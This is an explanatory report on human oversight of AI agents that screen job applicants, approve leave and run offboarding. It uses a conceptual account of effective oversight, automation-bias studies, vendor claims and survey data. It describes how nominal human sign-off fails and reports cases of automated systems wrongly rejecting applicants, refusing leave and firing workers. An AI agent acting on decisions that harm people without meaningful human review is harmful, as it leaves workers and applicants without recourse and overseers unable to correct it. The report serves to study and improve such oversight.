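# Human oversight of AI agents that make workplace decisions

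## What does it mean to keep human judgment at the centre?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, usually one with the authority to influence its operation or effects. In the workplace, the system may be an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps in other systems rather than only answer a question. Employers have begun to give agents work such as screening applicants, checking leave requests against policy, and offboarding, which covers final pay, return of equipment, records and removal of system access after a decision that someone is leaving. Employers and software firms commonly promise that a person will keep the final say.

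A company might advertise for a warehouse supervisor and have an AI agent compare four hundred applications with the job requirements. One applicant has run a hospital's supply store for six years, but the agent places her application in a queue with the note "reject: no logistics experience". A recruiter sees her name, the recommendation and the one-line reason, and clicks "approve". The company sends her a rejection email and records the rejection as a human decision.

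Whether the recruiter made that decision depends on whether they opened the application, had time to think about it, and could have decided the other way. The click doesn't show any of this. If running a hospital store counts as logistics, this was a wrongful rejection, meaning that the company rejected someone it should have accepted. A meaningful review would have had a fair chance of preventing it, because the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, and uses them. A nominal sign-off is an approval that is recorded as a human decision but has almost no chance of changing the result.

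### From scoring to acting

Older recruiting software mostly scores and ranks. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. A model takes the text of a job advertisement and a CV, predicts how well they match, lists the best matches for a recruiter, and does nothing further. Such software falls under the wider legal term "automated decision system", which covers any software whose score, ranking or recommendation makes or supports a decision about a person. A chatbot also leaves the next step to a person. A manager who asks ChatGPT to assess an employee still has to decide what to do with the answer.

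An agent carries on. It can break a goal such as filling a vacancy into steps, call on other software for each of them, and finish with little direction, which The Legal 500's *Agentic AI In The Workplace* (2026) describes as a move "from recommendation to action". The analyst Josh Bersin uses a car to make the contrast in TechTarget's *This could be the year AI automation takes over HR* (2026). An office assistant such as Microsoft Copilot is like power steering, he argues, and nowhere near a driverless car. (Bersin's own company sells an HR assistant and is building agents.)

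The person's remaining work depends on the agent's role in each task. Sometimes the agent only prepares information. The payroll director of Lindenwood University in St. Louis uses an agent from Workday, a large seller of HR software, to scan for missing data before payday, according to The Washington Post's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026). People still make every decision, but they work from material the agent has selected, so a CV summary that omits the hospital store harms the candidate's chances before anyone makes a recommendation.

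In other tasks the agent recommends an action. Workday's *Meet Payroll Agent* shows it tracing the cause of an odd pay run and proposing a fix, which a payroll worker called Carla then approves. The agent can also act itself. An illustration in Workday's *Meet Total Rewards Agent* (2026) shows an employee asking for a $500 stipend for new parents and the agent replying that it has processed the request, with no reviewer in the exchange. An agent can also do both in a single case. The warehouse agent recommended a rejection and, after the click, could send the email itself.

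### Where the person stands, and what the person checks

The recruiter in the example is a human in the loop, because a person must act on each case before a decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, an agent might approve two days of annual leave whenever the employee's leave balance and the staffing rules allow it, while an HR officer reviews the day's approvals and occasionally reverses one.

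Employers use both arrangements, and some use the less strict one for screening. *Nearly half of employers using AI in HR deploy it for recruitment* (The Business Times, 2026) reports on a Singapore National Employers Federation poll of 1,000 employers, conducted in June and July 2026. Of nearly 3,000 uses of AI in HR, 15% involved decisions without prior human sign-off. Almost three-quarters of those were routine or high-volume processes, which the federation says include résumé screening and skills assessments. Of the employers that allowed decisions without prior sign-off, 97% had named someone with the authority to reverse them. This safeguard helps a wrongly rejected applicant only if somebody notices the mistake.

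A person overseeing an agent can check what it produces, such as a score, a shortlist or a proposed rejection (output review). They can also check what it works from, such as criteria, policy text, data and instructions (input review). Suppose the instructions define logistics experience too narrowly, as work for a haulage or warehousing firm. A recruiter who reviews outputs has to catch that mistake in every application it affects, whereas a colleague who reads the instructions beforehand can correct it once. But input review will not reveal that the agent has misread a particular CV. Sterz and colleagues argue that understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output, and they point out that the EU AI Act's list of oversight measures does not mention input.

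Either kind of review can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. The recruiter who takes "no logistics experience" on trust is an example of the first. A payroll clerk who opens only the payslips the agent has flagged, and so misses an error in another, is an example of the second. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, and a long spell without bad consequences can then lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

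### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it and the person knows about both the harm and the action, can carry the action out, and wants to. They call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and define someone as effective in overseeing a system if and only if that person meets all four.

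Causal power is the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". For software that recommends which students a university should admit, they suggest, it may be enough that the person can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the supplier. The recruiter therefore needs a way to move the application back into consideration, and the hiring manager has to look at it. If the manager reads only the agent's shortlist, the recruiter has a "pseudo-option", a control that seems to influence the result but does not. An unattractive option still counts as causal power. A form that demands three paragraphs of justification for every reinstated applicant will discourage the recruiter from using that power, but does not remove it.

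Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation. The recruiter would need the application itself, the criteria, some idea of the mistakes this agent tends to make, and an understanding of what each option on the screen does. They would also need to know the trade, for example that a hospital store runs on stock control and deliveries. Their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but a one-line reason alone gives them no way to find out that the reason is wrong.

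In this account, a person has self-control if they can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion or boredom can remove that self-control, and oversight fails if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. This could happen to a recruiter who has two hundred near-identical rejections to clear in an afternoon. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of work, connects self-control to the design of the reviewer's job and recommends a stimulating task with room for autonomy. A quick decision can still be a real one. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who slams a stop button by reflex as self-controlled, so a two-second click could qualify if the recruiter had already read the file.

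Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which here means intending to prevent harm while giving other interests due weight. In HR, conflicting duties are probably a more common problem than malice. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to add people who look weaker on paper. Accountability can backfire in a similar way, because a reviewer who must file a report after every departure from the system's output may let doubtful outputs stand.

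On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Whatever the files show, the recruiter made the decision if and only if they had real power over the outcome, knew enough and were in command of their own actions. A recruiter can meet all three conditions and still decide badly or with prejudice, so protecting the applicant also requires the fourth.

Sterz and colleagues present this as a conceptual proposal, not an experimental finding. They concede that "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and warn against reading their account of responsibility as a legal test. Limited evidence suggests that people in such situations experience responsibility in similar terms. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a simulated drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw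 a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants who had one. These perceptions may differ in hiring.

Kaya and Bogers describe recruiters at Jobindex who plausibly meet the four conditions. These recruiters read the job advertisement, can choose whether to look through the recommended candidates, can search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves, and bear final responsibility for whom they contact. On average they view about 106 CVs for each job and contact 23 people. Kaya and Bogers judge that this arrangement meets the conditions, but they did not test this, and Kaya works for Jobindex. The case is still a useful contrast to the warehouse recruiter, who receives a finished verdict, because Jobindex recruiters build a list with the software's help.

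### What the software firms promise

Sellers' statements are evidence only of what the sellers promise. Workday divides decisions into three classes. In the first, software can largely automate high-volume, low-impact tasks with clear rules and reversible errors. In "human-in-the-loop" decisions, the AI proposes and people review and approve. In "human-in-command" decisions, which have a material legal, financial, ethical or personal impact, people make the final call and the AI only provides input. Workday adds that AI may screen candidates but should not reject them on its own.

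Rejecting a job applicant seems to belong in the human-in-command class, but a recruiter who clicks "approve" on a proposed rejection is doing what Workday describes under human in the loop. The two could look identical on a screen. The difference is whether the recruiter forms their own judgment.

Aashna Kircher, who manages HR products at Workday, told The Washington Post that a person should have the final say and remain accountable even after using an agent. Workday describes human oversight less consistently elsewhere. It promises oversight "at every step" in its Payroll Agent brochure, but says on the technical documentation's *Concept* page that the same agent performs actions with human intervention "when necessary", and advises customers to establish their own review practices. On its *AI Agents* page, Workday promises "appropriate" oversight of agents that complete tasks autonomously.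 "Every step" describes a human in the loop, while the other two phrases could also describe a human on the loop or someone less closely involved.

Other sellers speak of "human-led" decisions. Workable (2026), a recruiting software firm, uses the phrase in describing an agent that evaluated 1.2 million applications for more than 1,700 customers between May and November 2026. The agent selected over 350,000 candidates for further contact, and nearly 200,000 of them went on to talk to recruiters or hiring managers. People may well have led the decisions about those 200,000. For the other 850,000 or so applications, the agent's evaluation decided the outcome unless a recruiter went back to look at them, and Workable gives no figure for how often that happened. Cornerstone's *What does AI in HR technology actually look like in 2026?* (2026) stretches the phrase further by describing agents that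 make "human-led decisions" and carry out routine tasks with "minimal human input".

Some employers fall short of the promise to keep human judgment at the centre. The Washington Post cites a ResumeBuilder survey in which around 20% of the managers who used AI to manage people often let it decide without human input. Many of these managers were using general tools such as ChatGPT, without an HR vendor's approval screen. Among the large employers covered by *87% increased talent acquisition tech investment* (2026), from the recruitment services company Cielo, 61% reported human-in-the-loop guardrails, but only 43% audited their automated workflows for bias.

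### How many employers run HR agents

The most trustworthy figure, and the lowest, is that 4% of organisations use AI agents in HR. Cornerstone, a vendor, reports it from the Sapient Insights survey of HR systems. The survey drew on 9,886 HR professionals at 4,670 organisations, and TechIntelPro's *Sapient Insights 2025 HR Survey* (2025), which carries Sapient's announcement, describes it as non-sponsored. Sapient published the survey in November 2025, so the answers predate this year's products. Cornerstone adds a forecast that the share will triple within twelve months, which would bring it to about 12%.

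Higher figures come from smaller or looser surveys. HRD's *One-third of workers lack training on agentic AI* covers a People Managing People report in which 21% of HR professionals said agents were already in use, apparently counting use anywhere in the organisation. Culture Amp (2026), which sells employee-survey and performance software, found that 34% of 264 HR professionals used "agentic workflow support", a phrase that could cover many kinds of tools. According to The Legal 500, Gartner's survey of technology executives put the deployment of agents at 17% across all business functions.

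AI of any kind is much more common. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, polled its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. (SHRM gives 1,908 respondents in its text and 1,722 in its methodology, and did not weight the answers.) TechTarget quotes a Gartner analyst who said that 89% of HR leaders planned to use some form of agentic AI in 2026, but that most of Gartner's clients were still experimenting, mainly with generative AI. The 89% is therefore not a measure of use. A cautious estimate is that between 4% and perhaps a fifth of employers actually use HR agents.

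### Three views of the reviewer

On one view, human review protects people because a person can weigh ethics and social norms and recognise unusual cases, such as the storekeeper whose experience carries the wrong label. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught errors by automated systems. Kaya and Bogers found that outcomes at Jobindex were most gender-balanced where recruiters worked through the recommendations and then ran their own searches. HR professionals mostly hold this view. In *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 180 of them by the recruiting software firm Avature, 62% trusted AI to schedule interviews and 8% trusted it to make hiring decisions without human oversight.

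Critics respond that human review mainly shields automation from criticism. Sterz and colleagues attribute this argument mainly to Green, who analysed 41 policy documents. The argument is that people supervise these systems poorly, and that requiring them to do so may legitimise systems that are not good enough to use. If the critics are right, the recruiter's click does harm. The employer can claim that a person made the decision, the applicant has no reason to doubt it, and the recruiter is blamed for a result they had no practical way to change.

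A third view holds that human discretion makes good recommendations worse. Reviewers who distrust a system, or overrate their own judgment, override outputs that were accurate or fair (an override is a decision that departs from the agent's recommendation). Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, made the objection in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, saying that "not all humans are trustworthy". Employers often buy these systems to improve on human judgment and then appoint the same people to supervise them. In hiring, Kaya and Bogers cite several studies in which recruiters rated otherwise identical CVs differently according to the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity.

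The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the agent's recommendation, does not by itself show whether reviewers are exercising good judgment. Recruiters who override one recommendation in a hundred may be approving them with little scrutiny, or they may be carefully checking a very accurate agent. Recruiters who override one in five may be correcting the agent's mistakes about good applicants or acting on their own prejudices. Telling these apart requires checking whether the changed decisions were better than the recommendations they replaced, and how many of the accepted recommendations were mistaken.

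## How is the work divided in screening, leave approval and offboarding?

A reviewer can correct only the mistakes they see in time, and which ones those are depends on how the employer divides the work between people and AI agents. Employers usually divide it differently for screening applicants than for approving leave or offboarding employees.

The division of work depends first on how far the agent may go by itself. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) sort systems by the highest permission each has: to observe, to recommend, to prepare an action for someone's approval, or to execute it. Of the 40 works they coded, 27 describe systems that recommend, eight describe systems that prepare actions, and two describe systems that execute them, in both cases by talking to candidates. Zhao and Wei chose the works for variety, so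 these counts are not market shares. None of the 40 works establishes that a system can safely make the final employment decision.

It also matters whether a step is reversible, meaning that the employer can restore the earlier position before a mistake does lasting harm. This often depends more on time than on technology. An IT department can reactivate a login in a minute, but if a manager refuses leave for a funeral, granting it the week after doesn't help. Somebody also has to notice the mistake. The warehouse company could easily reopen the application of the hospital storekeeper it rejected, but she doesn't know why she failed and the company has no reason to check.

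### Screening, from criteria to interview

Screening begins before anyone applies, when a hiring manager and a recruiter settle what the job requires. One of them, or the agent, then turns this into criteria that software can apply. A small change of meaning at this point affects every applicant. Zhao and Wei give the invented example of a search for a senior engineer in which multilingual experience is preferred but not required. The system could treat this preference as a requirement without telling anyone, and exclude every applicant who doesn't meet it. It could also treat a CV that doesn't mention the right to work as proof that the applicant lacks it. In their design, a reviewer approves the lists of mandatory and preferred criteria before the search, and the system then marks each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown for each applicant.

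*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes in unusual detail how work is divided at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency gives it to one analyst. The analyst chooses filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the resulting profiles and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews and decides. TalentClue is a search platform, not an AI agent, and the human in the loop does far more than approve its results.

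Even so, the analyst can't see how TalentClue matches and ranks people, and nobody records which candidates a search leaves out. The agency also keeps no record of the keywords or of why anyone was included. Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over in the pipeline, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An analyst reading one set of profiles would have had little reason to notice their absence. Nor could the agency have noticed it from later results, because it doesn't systematically collect information about what happens to candidates after the shortlist.

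AI agents can take over more of the hiring process, according to two companies that sell HR software. Ankit Bhatnagar, product chief of PeopleStrong, writes in the Hindustan Times that a recruitment agent can write and post the advertisement, screen applications, coordinate interviews and give recruiters a ranked shortlist with notes. According to Workday's *AI Agents for HR*, agents can identify strong candidates and schedule their interviews "without human input".

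An agent that books interviews for the applicants it picks doesn't need to reject the others. They wait until the employer fills the vacancy, and then may receive a standard email. Unless someone intervenes, they are eliminated without a reviewer ever seeing a proposed rejection.

British employers seem to have adopted similar arrangements without intending to. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions. The employers had volunteered to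 talk to the regulator, so the findings may not represent employers in general. The ICO expects employers that include human review to apply it consistently to all candidates at a given stage, so reviewing only the shortlist would not meet this expectation.

Agents have also begun to conduct interviews. PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm, let researchers randomly assign about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. All of them had already passed an initial screening, according to the trial's registration, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025). Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, says that people assessed each applicant's interview and standardised test and made the hiring decision, whoever conducted the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel found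 that applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Because people made the hiring decisions, the experiment is not evidence for letting an agent make them. Zhao and Wei point out that most of the jobs were entry-level, and that some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical failures.

The information recruiters see affects whom they choose. *Better Together* (2025) describes experiments with real vacancies in which one group of recruiters worked from CVs and a CV score, while another group also had a report on a structured interview conducted by AI. Recruiters with the report picked candidates who had weaker CV scores but whose skills the AI rated more highly. Hiring managers, who did not know which group a candidate came from, then held their own interviews and passed or failed each person. A report like this might have shown that the hospital storekeeper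 knew stock control, but only if she had reached the interview.

IBM has decided not to use AI for screening at all. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of HR, writes in *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR* that the company worries an algorithm might reject candidates from non-traditional backgrounds. It does use AI to recommend pay rises, which managers then decide. (IBM also sells HR agents, and in *AI agents in human resources* its writers Hayes and Downie list filtering large pools of applicants among the uses of such agents.)

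### The errors a shortlist hides

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 are suitable. An agent advances 60 people, of whom 45 are suitable, and rejects the other 940.

| | Agent advances | Agent rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Unsuitable | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The agent has made 70 errors, because it advanced 15 people it should have rejected and rejected 55 it should have advanced. A recruiter who receives only the shortlist can see 15 of these errors, or 21%. If the recruiter catches 60% of those 15, they correct nine, which is 13% of the total:

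(15 ÷ 70) × 0.60 = 9 ÷ 70 ≈ 13%

More time or better training could help the recruiter catch more than 60% of the visible errors, but neither can raise the share of errors that are visible above 21%, because that depends on what the employer shows the recruiter. A recruiter who caught all 15 visible errors would still leave the 55 wrongful rejections uncorrected.

After the review, the list would still contain only 45 of the 100 suitable applicants. The review would look like a success anyway, because removing nine unsuitable people shortens the list to 51 and raises the share of suitable candidates on it from 75% to 88%. The hiring manager would meet better candidates and have no reason to complain.

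An employer with one job to fill may not mind, since 45 suitable candidates are plenty, but 55 people have lost their chance at the job. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as marking down unusual careers, similar software will reject the same kinds of people at every employer that uses it.

Zhao and Wei's general rule is that errors at an early stage limit what later stages can recover. Even a good final ranking can't include a candidate the search missed. Recruiters at Jobindex can look for missed candidates by searching the whole CV database themselves, but a recruiter with a closed list of 60 names can't.

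If the recruiter also saw the rejected applications, they could catch any of the 70 errors. However, only about one in 17 of the 940 rejections is wrong, 55 in all, and reading them all would use up much of the time that the agent saved. The employer could instead check a sample, and could also look for a common cause in the criteria. Suppose that 30 of the 55 happened because the instructions defined logistics too narrowly. Correcting the definition beforehand could prevent up to 30 errors, more than three times as many as the recruiter corrected on the shortlist, although a looser definition would probably also let through more unsuitable applicants.

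People who monitor only how many applicants pass can miss problems that show up in individual applications. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares a single automated judgment of each CV with an exchange between two agents, one for the candidate and one for the employer. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications, but not the same ones. Some applications that only one procedure had selected did not pass again when the researchers reran that procedure. The CVs were artificial, and the test doesn't establish which procedure chose better. But it suggests that some rejections depend on the procedure, or even the particular run, as well as on the applicant.

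An employer can withdraw a rejection until it fills the job. Holding rejection emails for a few days would have little downside and would keep that option open, provided someone reviews the rejections in that time. Having a reviewer may reassure applicants more than it helps them. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection, but the studies did not establish that the reviewed decisions were more accurate.

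### Leave: the balance check and the judgment

A leave request has fewer steps. An employee asks for certain dates, and the agent looks up the leave balance, the policy and the rota. The agent or a manager approves or refuses the request. The agent then tells the employee and updates the attendance and payroll records.

Checking an ordinary annual leave request is mostly arithmetic. An employee who has 12 days left and asks for three, with enough notice and enough colleagues at work, should get them. A manager adds little, except perhaps by noticing that the balance is wrong. A language model may help to interpret the request, but conventional software can do the arithmetic. LaMoreaux describes a 90-day pilot in which IBM tried generative AI on questions about employee benefits, where answers are either right or wrong, and found that some questions suited only the older technology.

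Other requests can't be settled by checking the leave balance. An employee who is off sick may not know when they will return, and may have medical details that their manager has no need to see. Someone with a disability may need more time off than the standard policy allows. A woman whose father has just had a fall needs leave today and cannot give two weeks' notice. If two nurses want the same week in August and the ward can spare only one, their manager may know that one has school-age children and the other would be just as happy with September, which a first-come, first-served rule would ignore. Several of these requests may also involve legal rights.

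An agent can collect the facts for such decisions, but someone at the employer has to decide which facts count. The manager therefore needs to see the employee's leave balance, their reasons, any earlier arrangements and the effect on colleagues. If the agent forwards only "refuse: insufficient notice", the manager is in the same position as the recruiter who read "no logistics experience".

According to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, the company's employees can submit vacation requests through an agent called AskHR, which handles routine enquiries while human advisers handle complex ones. IBM does not specify there who approves the leave. It also sells the software that AskHR runs on.

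IBM's best-known figure for AskHR, 94%, is the share of its 11.5 million interactions in 2024 that stayed within the system, according to IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*. The other 6% went to an HR specialist. Later descriptions of the figure go further. IBM iX, the company's agency arm, describes 94% of enquiries as "resolved instantly", and Entrepreneur's *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* reports an IBM executive's claim that AskHR automated 94% of simple tasks such as vacation requests. But an interaction can also stay within AskHR because the employee believed a wrong answer or gave up, so the figure doesn't show how many enquiries were resolved.

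A wrong answer can have the same effect as a refusal. If the woman whose father has fallen asks whether she can take time off, and the agent wrongly tells her the policy doesn't cover it, she may never apply. Her manager then has no refused request to review, just as the recruiter had no proposed rejections for the people missing from the shortlist.

Employees also need a way to reach a person. LaMoreaux recounts that in 2018 IBM closed its HR phone line and email address overnight for all 350,000 employees, and withdrew HR partners from first-line managers. The department's net promoter score, which measures how willing users are to recommend a service, fell from +19 to −35. It has since risen to +74, so most employees probably now find AskHR useful, but an overall score doesn't measure how people with unusual requests have fared.

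Automatic approval of leave is usually safer than automatic refusal. If an agent wrongly approves two days of holiday, the employer loses two days' work or pays for cover. A manager who notices in time can ask the employee to choose other dates, though this is harder once the employee has booked a flight. If the agent wrongly refuses, the employee may miss an operation or a funeral, and the employer can't undo that afterwards. Wrong refusals are also harder to detect, because a short-staffed manager will notice that someone is away, but an employee who believes a refusal may just come to work.

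Many designs therefore let the agent approve requests within set limits and send only the refusals to a person. This also saves managers' time, since most requests for annual leave are probably routine, and gives employees a person to challenge when a request is refused. Bhatnagar describes a similar division in payroll, where an agent fixes issues within its limits and passes exceptions to staff. Workday's division is looser, because its agents can recognise an unusual benefits request and "either make the adjustment" themselves or flag it to a person. The employer would still have to decide which requests the agents may handle themselves.

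Sending proposed leave refusals to a person works only if that person answers in time. If a request sits in a manager's queue until the date has passed, the employee loses the leave even though nobody refused it. The employer needs either a deadline and a substitute reviewer, or a rule that the agent approves low-risk requests when nobody replies.

Errors can also occur after leave is approved. In 2021 The New York Times investigated Amazon's handling of leave, which relied on ordinary software and overstretched staff rather than AI agents. Marketplace's *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs* (2021), an interview with the reporters, mentions pay errors at up to 179 sites, as well as mistaken terminations. The Independent adds that attendance software recorded some workers on medical leave as absent and automatically fired them. Tara Jones, a warehouse worker in Oklahoma,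 wrote to Jeff Bezos after $90 went missing from several of her pay cheques, according to Fortune's *Amazon has a paid leave problem that costs workers money* (2021). The Week's *Amazon concedes its paid and unpaid leave system is 'deficient'* reports that Amazon administrators had warned that the leave systems were "prone to delay and error".

Workers who tried to correct such mistakes often struggled to reach anyone. The Markup's *An Amazon Warehouse Worker's Life Turned Upside Down After She Was Hospitalized* (2022) reports that contact with HR and benefits often went through apps, and describes six other workers who had trouble getting adequate leave. A manager who reviewed only refusals would have missed these failures, because the problem was in the records that followed the decision. A person or a separate automatic check has to confirm that approved leave has reached both the attendance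 system and payroll before either system acts on an unexplained absence.

### Offboarding: deciding to dismiss and carrying it out

In the cases at Amazon, a faulty attendance record led directly to dismissal. Offboarding should start only after an employee has resigned, a contract has ended, or a person with authority has decided to dismiss someone. Unlike disabling a badge, deciding whether to dismiss someone requires evidence and judgment.

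SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative* describes a strict version of this division while promoting Clearbrief, a start-up in SHRM's accelerator programme. Clearbrief's software arranges emails and other documents into timelines and draft reports, and links each statement to its source. Investigators conduct the interviews, assess who is telling the truth, and decide whether misconduct occurred and whether it warrants discipline. Clearbrief's founder, Jacqueline Schafer, argues that AI shouldn't even take a first pass at these judgments, because its suggestion could influence the investigator. This goes further than having a human in the loop, since the investigator has no recommendation to approve. However, Schafer is arguing for her own product, and a selective timeline could still steer an investigator.

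Not every company has kept people in charge of the decision to dismiss a worker. In *Automated Dismissal Decisions, Data Protection and The Law of Unfair Dismissal*, Collins (2021) recalls Bloomberg's reports about people "fired by a machine", including Stephen Normandin, who had been a contract driver for Amazon Flex for several years. Carefully checking the steps after termination would be too late for workers in his position, because the mistake to look for is in the decision to dismiss them.

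When an employee is leaving, an HR officer typically enters a final date, and the remaining work follows from that record. IT disables accounts, building security cancels the badge, payroll calculates final pay, a manager collects the laptop, and HR closes the file. An agent could run most of this sequence, and there is good reason to let it, because former employees who keep their passwords are a security risk. But the reviewer might see only a list of completed steps. To catch a false record, they would need to see the resignation letter or dismissal decision behind it.

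Documented cases of named employers using AI agents in offboarding are hard to find. The clearest account of what can go wrong involves ordinary automation at an unnamed firm in Los Angeles. In BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018), Ibrahim Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract when his key card stopped working. His former manager, whom the firm had laid off, had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. The system flagged Diallo as an ex-employee and sent a series of orders, each triggering the next. By the following day he had lost access to every system except one Linux machine, and two people arrived to escort him from the building.

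His superiors knew this was wrong. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Diallo recalls his director telling him that he still had a job and should come back the next day. But neither she nor his manager could stop the orders, and the firm took three weeks to find the cause. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, the managers had no causal power over the system, and they also lacked epistemic access until they found the missed renewal. Diallo lost three weeks' pay. When he returned, his colleagues had become distant, and he soon decided to move to another job.

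The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* blames the absence of AI, contrary to the usual lesson. It argues that a person forgot to renew Diallo's contract and unintelligent systems acted on the lapse. A capable agent might have noticed that Diallo was still coming to work and that his director had vouched for him. But an agent that trusted the faulty record could have done the damage faster and in more places. Whether an agent improves on the old system depends on whether it looks for evidence against the record and stops when it finds some.

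Diallo's termination record was false because he wasn't leaving. A premature record names someone who is leaving but takes effect too early. For example, an employee whose resignation takes effect on 30 June could lose her email on 1 June, or someone whose manager plans to dismiss them on Friday could find out on Thursday when their badge stops working. A reviewer who checks only whether the person is leaving will miss the problem.

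Some of the resulting harm is easy to repair. IT can restore a suspended account, but perhaps not a deleted mailbox. Payroll can send missing wages later, but by then the employee may have paid the rent late or borrowed money. If two guards have escorted the employee past colleagues, no later correction can undo that.

After a termination is recorded, the agent should confirm it before taking any action that would harm someone if the record were wrong. It should ask a person who knows the facts, such as the current manager or the HR officer who holds the resignation letter, to confirm the name, the reason and the exact time. It shouldn't rely on the manager listed in the old record, who may have left, as in Diallo's case. If a contract date has expired, the agent should ask about it, and if nobody answers, it should ask someone else rather than take silence as agreement.

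A dismissed system administrator could do serious damage in an hour, so in an urgent case the person who makes the decision can confirm it on the spot and the agent can suspend access at once. Deleting accounts and data can wait, because suspension removes the immediate risk and is much easier to reverse. By default, payroll should continue until a person has confirmed the final date, because an employer can usually cope with one overpayment better than an employee can cope with a missing month's wages.

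Confirmation will sometimes fail, so a manager needs a way to stop the whole sequence. Zhao and Wei argue that AI agents that can act in recruiting need tested permissions, confirmation, records of what they did, and rollback, which means restoring the earlier state. They add idempotency, meaning that repeating a command has no further effect. These requirements also suit offboarding. An agent that restarts after a fault should not issue final pay twice, and one instruction from Diallo's director should have cancelled the orders still waiting and reversed those already complete.

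The table gives the last useful point for each kind of review.

| Task | Input review | Output review | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Before the agent applies the criteria | Before the employer fills the job, and only if the reviewer can see rejected applications | A wrongful rejection after someone else has the job |
| Leave | Before the agent applies the balance, policy and staffing rules | For refusals, before the requested date; for approvals, before attendance or payroll software acts on the record | A missed operation, funeral or day of care |
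| Offboarding | Before a termination record triggers any action | After access is suspended, but before a missed payday or the deletion of data | Lost data, money trouble after missed pay, a public removal from the building |

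## Do reviewers catch the agent's mistakes or follow them?

In most experiments, people who choose from an AI's recommendations correct only part of its bias, so their choices are still biased in the same direction. Recruiters who can also look for candidates elsewhere seem to do better. Researchers have mostly tested software that only recommends, rather than AI agents that also act, but a recruiter who reads an agent's "reject: no logistics experience" faces much the same choice about whether to follow it.

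Two recent studies seem to contradict each other. In one, people copied an AI's racial bias almost exactly. In the other, recruiters contacted a more even mix of women and men than their software had recommended.

### People who copied the AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to choose candidates for interview. The most common answer to a question about experience of hiring or managing staff was "a small amount", given by 39%. Each participant received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, whichever candidates they chose, and the candidates were fictitious, so a bad choice had no consequences for them or for real applicants.

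For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and had to choose three. Four CVs suited the job, two from White men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled each candidate's race. The researchers included a fifth man, whose experience was in a different occupation, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. The 16 occupations were either well paid and high in status, such as sales engineer, or poorly paid and low in status, such as housekeeper.

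Anyone who chose three of the four suitable men had to take two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often people chose two White men. Participants made their first choice without AI. They then saw three more vacancies in random order, with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set these recommendations themselves. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, or reversed those rates to favour the other group. For severe bias, the AI recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.

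The table compares how often the AI favoured White candidates with the estimated probability that participants did.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
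| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

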